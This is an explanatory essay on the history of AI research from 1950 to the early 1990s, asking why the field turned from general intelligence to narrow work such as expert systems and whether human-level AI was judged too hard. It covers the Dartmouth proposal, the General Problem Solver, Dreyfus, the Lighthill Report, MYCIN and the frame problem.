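# Why mainstream AI research paid little attention to general intelligence, and whether it can be replicated soon

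## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The researchers who launched the modern field of artificial intelligence (AI) at Dartmouth College in 1956 had a similar goal in mind. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist whose career covered nearly the whole life of the field, wrote in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that the early field's main goal was to invent programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. A major shift of emphasis followed, towards programs that were highly competent in one area of expertise and useless outside it.

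From the 1970s until about 2020, most AI researchers worked on specific problems such as recognising speech or playing chess, and many of them said that human-level intelligence was too complex to replicate soon. By 2026 the largest AI companies had declared human-level intelligence their goal. In September of that year, OpenAI suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived. George Musser examines this claim in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

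The long period in between raises two questions: why the field mostly left its original goal alone, and whether "too complex, not soon" was a sound judgement. Answering one doesn't settle the other. Researchers could have avoided AGI because nobody would fund it and still have been right about the difficulty. They could also have sincerely thought it out of reach and been wrong.

### AGI, human-level AI and narrow AI

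Human-level AI is the older name for the same goal, used by the founders' generation. Narrow AI, by contrast, is a system that does one task or one family of tasks, such as speech recognition or chess.

Agreement on the meaning of AGI doesn't go much further than that. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions of AGI or something close to it. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, but this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it is unclear which tasks qualify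 and what "most" means. OpenAI's definition also leaves out abilities that have no clear price. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan emphasised learning, defining AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. The psychologist Gary Marcus added reliability, and proposed tests that include working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. A machine would need a body for that, whereas most of the other definitions concern only mental work.

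Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put several of these definitions on one scale. They rate a machine by how well it performs on most cognitive tasks, and above the lowest level they compare it with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Definitions that roughly fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI |
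| Competent AGI | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Legg; Shanahan |
| Exceptional AGI | At least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |

The top and bottom rows are so far apart that two people can agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one has the bottom row in mind and the other the top.

The choice of comparison group also matters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing machines on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting what share of people the machine beats on each. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults instead, which sets a much higher bar for specialised tasks such as programming, since the median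 adult can't program at all. A definition common in expert surveys requires machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A forecast of AGI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster meant. Some of the people building these systems no longer look for a threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

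### Generality is not the same as skill

Musser uses a pocket calculator and an early large language model (a program that learns from a mass of text to predict the next word) to show that level of intelligence and generality are independent dimensions, and much of the confusion about AGI comes from treating them as one. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than any person and can do nothing else. The language model was general enough to attempt a translation, a poem or a sum, though it did many of these things badly.

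Morris and colleagues make the same separation. They define "performance" as how well a system does a given task compared with humans, and "generality" as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Their table lists calculator software as "Narrow Non-AI", so they agree that the calculator is narrow but don't count it as AI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is a better example of a strong narrow system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) calls it "Virtuoso Narrow AI", near the top of the scale for skill and at the bottom for breadth. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT, as of September 2023, at the "Emerging" level on the general side of their table, even though they judged it competent at short essays and simple coding.

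So a field can improve its systems at one task after another for decades without any single system becoming more general. A victory at chess is evidence of progress towards AGI only if the methods carry over to other tasks, and researchers have to argue that separately in each case.

The boundary between narrow and general is not sharp. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) defined intelligence as whatever enables an entity to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. Because different environments require many different capabilities, he thought there were several continua of intelligence, none with particularly sharp breaks. Language models make the boundary even harder to draw because they are initially trained on one task, predicting text. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this task is special because a system can't master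 it without learning grammar and a good deal about the world. Even if he overstates how much a system must learn, narrowness is better judged by the range of things a system can do than by the number of tasks it was trained on.

### Two senses of copying

In the phrase "too complex to replicate", "replicate" can mean two things. It can mean reproducing what human intelligence does, by any mechanism that works, or reproducing the brain's own mechanism in a computer, which in its full version is called whole brain emulation. A calculator replicates mental arithmetic only in the first sense, because it doesn't do arithmetic the way a person does.

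AI researchers have mostly meant the function. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, described the aim as getting machines to "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*). Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. Burnell and colleagues likewise look at what a system accomplishes and stay agnostic about how, citing the vision scientist David Marr for the distinction. The earliest known definition of AGI, from 1997, is an exception because it required systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" as well as to be able to do a person's work.

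Morris and colleagues object to tying AGI to the brain in this way. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, are only loosely inspired by the brain and don't need human-like learning to perform well, so strictly imitating the brain doesn't look necessary. This is good evidence that a machine can do much of what the brain does without working the same way. In 2023 it was weaker evidence that a machine could do all of it, since Morris and colleagues rated that year's transformers no higher than "Emerging".

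The distinction between copying the brain and reproducing its function matters for arguments from complexity. The brain's billions of neurons and their connections are a direct obstacle to copying it. They are an obstacle to reproducing its function only if nothing much simpler than a brain can do what a brain does, and that claim needs its own defence.

Whether a machine is conscious is a different question. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, with understanding and other mental states. A machine could match people at every cognitive task without settling whether that view is correct.

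### Whose neglect, and when

Mainstream researchers are those who publish at the main AI conferences and in the main journals, as distinct from the small community that called its own work AGI. The division is rough. Legg, who helped name that community, also co-wrote both Google DeepMind papers on measuring AGI. Nilsson, who was as mainstream as anyone in the field, spent years urging his colleagues to return to human-level intelligence.

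Mainstream AI research paid little attention to general intelligence only for a limited period. It was an aim of the field's founders, became a minority interest from the 1970s, and is now a declared goal of the largest companies. Work aimed directly at general intelligence declined in the middle period, but many of the people who no longer worked on it may well have still hoped for it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, looking back in 2018, thought that human-level intelligence had attracted most researchers to the field for its first sixty years. This is compatible with Nilsson's account, because Brooks was describing what drew people in and Nilsson what kind of program they went on to build.

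Some of them could also have seen narrow work as a route to the general goal. In 1995 Nilsson expected that programs with general, humanlike competence would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. A researcher who believed that could spend a career on speech recognition without giving up on the general goal. Nilsson also thought the field was starting to return to general programs, but that shift began roughly 25 years later.

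The end of the period is easier to see. OpenAI's mission, which Morris and colleagues quote, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In April 2025 the company raised up to $40 billion with the explicit objective of funding AGI research, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Some researchers now publish against the goal because they think it has too much influence, which is hard to imagine happening in 1995. One example is *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

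### Three explanations

The plainest explanation for why so much of the work went elsewhere is that the problem looked too hard. Brooks thinks the lack of success shows that the goal is very hard, rather than that researchers lacked diligence or brilliance. Nilsson, in *Routes to the Summit*, also calls human-level AI an extremely difficult task and compares it to climbing an unconquered peak. But these judgements were made afterwards, and a goal can turn out to be hard without that being why people left it. Physicists, for example, have kept working on controlled fusion since the 1950s. Better evidence would come from researchers who tried general methods, ran into specific obstacles, and said at the time that those obstacles made them change course. It would also help to find that people with secure positions were just as pessimistic as everyone else, and that opinion changed when technical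 results did.

Another explanation is that narrow work was measurable and fundable. A researcher can report a speech recogniser's error rate, a sponsor can compare it with last year's, and someone may want to buy the product. There was no agreed test for general intelligence, and it is not obvious what a grant committee could have asked to see after three years. Nilsson's history of the field covers the 1970s and early 1980s under the heading "Applications and Specializations", which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since people may specialise for other reasons. The evidence to look for is in funders' terms and researchers' own accounts of why they changed topic. If money was the reason, laboratories with patient sponsors should have stayed with general problems for longer, and interest in AGI should have returned when funding for it did. Evidence that well-funded researchers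 freely chose narrow problems would count against this explanation.

The remaining explanation is that ambition could damage a researcher's reputation. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase". Ciro Santilli, on his personal website, reproduces a passage in which Nilsson describes colleagues who had made solid progress and did not want to "risk losing our respectability". Nilsson thought this conservatism had pushed the field from "strong AI" towards "weak AI". He used the first term for the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence and the second for building aids to human thought, which is not how Searle used them. Both men wanted more work on general intelligence, so they had reason to favour an explanation that blames timidity. Nilsson is the better witness, because he was reporting what he heard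 inside the mainstream, while Goertzel belonged to the group that felt dismissed. Stronger evidence would be researchers saying one thing in private and another in print, or referees rejecting papers for their subject rather than their quality.

These explanations are hard to separate because each can produce the others. When an ambitious project fails, researchers learn that the problem is harder than they thought, sponsors become wary, and the next person to propose something similar looks foolish. One failure can then serve as evidence for all three explanations. The most useful episodes are those in which only one factor changed, for example when a technical result arrived before funding did. Anonymous surveys are also useful because researchers can give an early date without risking their reputations. If their anonymous estimates were as distant as their public ones, fear for their reputations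 probably did not explain their public pessimism.

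## 1950 to 1974: general intelligence as the founding aim

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling them apart after five minutes. The interrogator may ask about anything, so a machine built for a single task would fail quickly. Turing suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving a machine sense organs and teaching it as one teaches a child.

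Five years later McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, called for ten men to spend two months studying the subject. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their seven topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, creativity and machines that improve themselves, and none was an application. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too small and slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. They hoped to make a significant advance on at least one of the topics in a single summer.

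### What the founders predicted

Histories of AI often quote two forecasts from the following decade. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked up the originals of many such predictions to see what the forecasters had meant. Simon's sentence, often dated to 1965, comes from a 1960 text. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of open-ended problem solving and jobs that depend on meeting others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage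 in a job that a machine also does well, if the machine is more useful elsewhere. Simon was still claiming that machines would be technically able to do any job by about 1980, though not that they would do everything more cheaply than people.

Muehlhauser finds better reason to discard the most extreme quotation of the period. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. In the same article, Life called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor, could explore the moon on its own for months.

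Even without that quotation, the leading figures were very optimistic. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He and many of his colleagues believed that whatever produced great play would turn out to be the core of intelligence in general. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine that far surpasses any human mind to about 1994, give or take ten years.

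It is harder to say how typical these people were. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and only five of the 65 forecasts in a collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists. Some prominent researchers were doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked whether he would live long enough to collect. But Muehlhauser found no other pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists from those years. The record is consistent with a field in which a few people were outspoken optimists and nobody recorded the expectations of the majority until 1972.

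### The General Problem Solver

The founders also tried to build what they were predicting. In 1957 Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS). It was "general" because they kept the problem-solving method separate from the facts about any particular problem. To set it a task, a person had to describe the possible states, the operators that turn one state into another, the conditions each operator needs, and a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference from the goal.

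1. It compares the current state with the goal. If they match, it stops.
2. If they differ, it picks the most important difference and looks in the table for an operator that reduces it.
3. If the operator's conditions hold, it applies the operator and returns to the first step.
4. If they don't hold, it makes meeting them a subgoal and runs the whole procedure on that subgoal before coming back to the operator.

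When an approach fails, the program backs up and tries another operator. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis and illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the goal is distance, which a car reduces. The car won't start because it needs a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the subgoal. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the next subgoal is to telephone them.

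The same procedure could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of rings from peg to peg. This was real evidence that one method could serve several tasks. But a person had already done much of the work by entering the relevant knowledge, such as that cars reduce distance and need batteries, in a form the program could use. This takes a page or so for a puzzle, but nobody knew how to do it for the everyday world.

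McCarthy thought schemes of this kind were responsible for some of the field's bad forecasts. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his answer to a British critic of the field, he wrote that researchers occasionally find a format that seems to fit any problem, given the relevant human knowledge. He gave GPS as an example and wrote that belief in it had led to published predictions. He thought these might have come true on time if its inventors had been right about the format.

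### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and offers 10 choices at each step, which gives 10^20 possible paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second would need 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years, to check them all. In general, *n* choices at each of *r* steps give *n*^*r* paths, so the number grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Faster hardware helps very little, because with 10 choices at each step, a machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

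The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that tells the program which paths to try first or which to ignore. GPS used one when it considered only operators that reduce a difference, and another when it broke a problem into subgoals. Simple arithmetic shows how much both can reduce the search.

| Search | Paths to check | Time at a million paths a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 steps, 10 choices at each | 10^20 | About 3 million years |
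| 20 steps, with a heuristic that leaves 3 choices at each | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 40 steps, with the same heuristic | 1.2 × 10^19 | About 385,000 years |
| 20 steps, 10 choices at each, split at a known halfway point | 20 billion | Under 6 hours |

The reductions are enormous, but a heuristic that leaves several choices open, as in the third row, only slows the exponential growth. A program that does well on small problems can therefore still fail on ones twice as long. The split in the last row requires a state halfway along a solution, and finding one may be as hard as solving the original problem. Heuristics can also discard the right answer. McCarthy observed that chess programs usually went wrong because they had never searched the relevant line of play.

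Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher and gave examples of how knowledge can overcome it. DENDRAL, a program developed by Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. One compound Michie listed had a formula with 11,428,365 possible structures. Chemical theory and data from a mass spectrometer cut these to 22,366, and a further measurement left one. For certain classes of compound, DENDRAL outperformed chemists with doctorates. But its success depended on facts about chemistry, which are of no use for playing chess or reading a newspaper.

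Michie's other example, a puzzle of McCarthy's, is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Searching through arrangements is hopeless on a large enough board. But each domino covers one white square and one black one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can work. A program that has these facts in the right form needs no search. Michie added that nobody had yet devised a program that could find such a form for itself.

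These numbers are a good argument against blind search. The Dartmouth proposal had already noted that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient, and McCarthy insisted that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The numbers are a weaker argument that human-level AI is out of reach, because people also solve long problems and their brains face the same explosion. Researchers in the 1960s lacked a general way for a machine to acquire the knowledge that makes search unnecessary.

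### Dreyfus: not a matter of degree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI had a more basic problem than search. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI programme. Newell and Simon headed the programme, according to Brey (2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) attacked the belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. That belief implied that early successes on simple tasks were first steps towards general intelligence, which Dreyfus denied.

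Dreyfus named three human abilities that the programs of the day lacked. The first is "fringe consciousness", as when a chess player vaguely senses the whole board and feels drawn to a weak spot without checking every move. The second is telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. The third is tolerance of ambiguity, which lets a listener follow a sentence from its context without first ruling out every other meaning. He sorted intelligent activities into four types and argued that only two, memorised associations and simple formal games, could be programmed without these abilities. The other two were complex games such as chess, and everyday activities with no fixed rules, such as understanding language. He argued that these would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

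In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus criticized the assumptions he thought lay behind the field's confidence. The main ones were that the mind works by applying rules to separate facts, and that everything we know about the world can be written down as such facts. He argued that people rely on bodily skill and a feel for their situation, and that trying to turn these into a list of facts would never end.

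The replies were mostly hostile. Newell and Simon criticised the RAND paper vigorously. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter, headed "Liars?", on whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. AI researchers also answered Dreyfus with a chess program. He had written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to MIT's Mac Hack. The loss refuted a careless remark but did not answer his argument about language and common sense.

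Muehlhauser read the original paper expecting to side with the researchers, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that the field had hardly responded to Dreyfus and had often misrepresented him when it did. Dreyfus was partly to blame, because he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods then in use. His criticism holds up well as a criticism of those methods, but taken literally it implied that ordinary computers would never play great chess, and one beat the world champion in 1997. Dreyfus also claimed that progress had to wait for something like a brain. That is a claim about what it takes to copy intelligence, and the failures of one style of programming can't establish it. Only Dreyfus built a case on this doubt, but some people inside the field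 shared it. Shannon had suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, with each function spread over many components.

### Lighthill: general methods had failed

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an opinion from outside the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with comments from four other scientists in a volume known as the Lighthill Report (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

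Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had produced respectable if disappointing results. Category B, which he called "building robots", covered general work on language, vision and problem solving that served neither purpose directly, and he found very little in it to justify the money. Researchers had hoped for widely applicable techniques, but had learned that programs succeeded only when someone built in detailed knowledge of a particular problem. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played only as well as a good English county club player, and their way of evaluating positions came entirely from human experience. Lighthill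 singled out one general cause of these disappointments, which was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

The best counterexample Lighthill knew of was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It had restored some researchers' optimism. Lighthill admired it but noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject. He called the general-purpose program "as remote as ever", but he refused to speculate beyond 2000, so he was not claiming that such a program was impossible.

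Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, replied in the same volume that category B was the centre of the field. He said "B" should stand for basic research into how any mechanism can behave intelligently, and that most of the ideas used in the other two categories had come from it. He thought nobody could yet know whether heuristics would cope with large bodies of knowledge, and he called Lighthill's pessimism about this almost an act of faith. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which are useful for testing theories of flight even though they don't fly. He also objected that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers' work but had not asked for their views. McCarthy, writing separately, objected that the three categories left no room for the field's main scientific task, the study of problem solving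 in its own right.

The replies show that Lighthill misjudged what basic research is for, but they do much less to answer his evidence. Sutherland agreed that no one could yet see how to get a program to create its own heuristics, and McCarthy called the field "only moderately successful" so far. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who also commented, basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions. Lighthill was right that a general-purpose program was not close in 1973.

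He was less fair about motives. He suggested that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, and Sutherland pointed out that a scientist's unconscious wishes have no bearing on the value of the work. A senior scientist could mock general AI in an official document, which is some evidence that ambition was damaging researchers' reputations. The American researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on "the border of crackpottery".

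### Michie's poll

Michie's article also contains the first known survey of when experts expected human-level AI. In 1972 someone, possibly Michie himself, put the question to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) includes a table of what appear to be the same results. As Muehlhauser reads them, 27 per cent expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years.

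Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and puts their median answer at 50 years, further away than in almost all later surveys, so they do not appear to have been swept up in hype. She warns that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who thought 35 years may have ticked 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that little is known about how the poll was run, and nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

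Still, the poll is the best evidence from the period on why the field lost its early confidence. Michie reported only totals, so respondents had little reason to fear for their reputations, yet almost three quarters thought the goal was more than 20 years away. They also answered before the Lighthill Report came out, so they can't have been reacting to it. Their answers support the explanation that the problem looked too hard. But more than a quarter expected success by 1992, so the majority view was far from a consensus.

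In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss the dangers that machines of human-comparable intelligence might bring. They said it was too early to speculate about the effects on society. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that they were being disingenuous, partly because their funding was under threat.

### Funders turn to applied work

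The editors who later republished the Lighthill Report describe a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and at the research council. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the report as the basis for ending AI support at all but two universities. Because Lighthill had approved of automation and brain research, the damage fell mainly on the general work between them, his category B. He had forecast that if this work kept failing to reach its aims, it would lose prestige and then money.

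American funders had begun to lose patience earlier. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Three years later Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had certain limits, and support for neural network research almost disappeared.

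The wider change came through the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which paid for much of the country's AI research. In the 1960s ARPA had given a few laboratories large sums and let them decide how to use the money. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the agency, renamed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972, kept asking researchers to show what their work would do for the armed forces. A program that could solve puzzles of every kind was hard to defend on those terms, and much harder than one that could recognise speech or interpret sonar signals.

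Nilsson thought that the amendment and the Lighthill Report had both made basic AI research harder in the 1970s. But he noted that the promise of important applications kept overall funding up, and he dated the field's "boomtimes" from about 1975. If he is right, researchers who gave up on general programs could often move to better-funded applied work.

Changes in funding do not fully explain changes in opinion about AI. Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult", and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. This is one man's memory, but the loss of confidence he describes came after a period of growth and had a technical cause.

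## 1975 to 1993: expert systems, common sense and a second loss of confidence

After the Lighthill Report and the first funding cuts, the most successful AI programs came from researchers who had stopped looking for general methods. They built expert systems, which held a specialist's knowledge of one subject, usually as several hundred if-then rules. DENDRAL had already shown in chemistry how much such knowledge could achieve. Its co-developer Edward Feigenbaum adapted a phrase of Michie's to coin the term "knowledge engineering" for getting knowledge out of experts and into programs. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the new vocabulary came into general use only around 1975.

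### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

The best-known expert system was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford wrote to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and the team had added almost 300 more by 1978. The program works backwards from its goal. To recommend a treatment, it must determine whether the patient has an organism that needs treating, so it looks for rules that could settle that. It then looks for further rules to check the conditions of those rules. It prompts the doctor directly for laboratory results, and for anything its rules can't determine.

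One rule concerns an organism that stains gram-negative (a standard laboratory test), is rod-shaped and grows in air. If all three conditions hold, the organism probably belongs to a family of gut bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. The expert who supplied the rule gave it a "certainty factor" of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (ruled out) to +1 (certain). Suppose the evidence about a particular organism is mixed:

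1. The program looks up the stain and finds "gram-negative" with certainty 1.0.
2. It finds "rod" with certainty 0.8 and "grows in air" with certainty 0.6. All three figures are above 0.2, the level at or below which it treats a condition as false, so the rule applies.
3. It takes the weakest figure, 0.6, as its confidence in the conditions as a whole.
4. It multiplies this by the rule's own certainty, 0.6 × 0.8, and records the conclusion with certainty 0.48.

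If another rule supports the same conclusion with certainty 0.5, the program combines the two figures *x* and *y* as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. Agreeing evidence pushes the figure towards 1 but never past it. These numbers are not probabilities, and Shortliffe's team chose the 0.2 threshold by trial. A doctor who wondered why the program was asking a question could have it display the rule it was working on.

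*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who did not know how the program worked. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and several less experienced people each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside experts judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

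| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most experts accepted the treatment (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Five specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 |
| Senior resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings and the best specialist 50. The program was about as good as a good specialist at this task, which is impressive for a few hundred rules, but the difference over ten cases is too small to show that it was better.

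Expert systems also made money. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers assembled from thousands of optional parts, and customers often ordered combinations that would not work together. DEC failed several times to automate order checking before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote an expert system to do it, later known as XCON. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year. Feigenbaum (1988), in *The Rise of the Expert Company*, devoted chapters to users such as IBM, Toyota and American Express.

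XCON saved DEC money but took a lot of work to maintain. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, reported in *R1 And Beyond* that the system had 750 rules on delivery in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later. The company's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of any expert system, because somebody has to keep adding what the human experts learn.

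### Just outside the subject

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) called these programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limits. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first, because the diarrhoea also needs treating. MYCIN had information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. When a doctor entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response".

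Douglas Lenat, who left Stanford to work on this problem full time, gave the example of a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from his project, lists some of the facts such a program lacks, including "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

These examples are easy to overstate, because nobody would ask a dermatology program about a car, and doctors know that cholera patients need fluids. In notes from 1983, McCarthy asked whether MYCIN needed to detect absurdities such as pregnant two-year-old boys, and answered "Probably not". MYCIN never went into routine use, but the experts he consulted disagreed about why. Some said it only needed a way to incorporate new discoveries, while others thought it was unusable because it couldn't detect its own limitations.

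In *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), McCarthy wrote that many useful programs get by without much common sense but that "general intelligence requires it". If he was right, researchers could write profitable programs for decades without working on the main obstacle to human-level AI. He also complained that far too few scientists were working on common sense, even though the subject was popular at the time. This fits the explanation that narrow work paid better, although McCarthy also said that common sense had proved very difficult to formalize.

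### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had run into one of those difficulties in 1969, when they tried to describe the effects of actions in mathematical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object gives it a new colour and another that moving it gives it a new position. The program paints the object blue, then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows logically from the rules, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

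The programmer can add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions don't change most properties, so a program with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* such statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000, almost all of them too obvious for a person to think of.

A better remedy is a single general assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic can't express this, because adding a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers spent much of the 1980s and 1990s building logics in which it can, and eventually more or less solved the technical problem.

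Philosophers used the name for something wider, which McCarthy thought was a different problem. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett described a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. It has just established that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is listing the thousands it must ignore.

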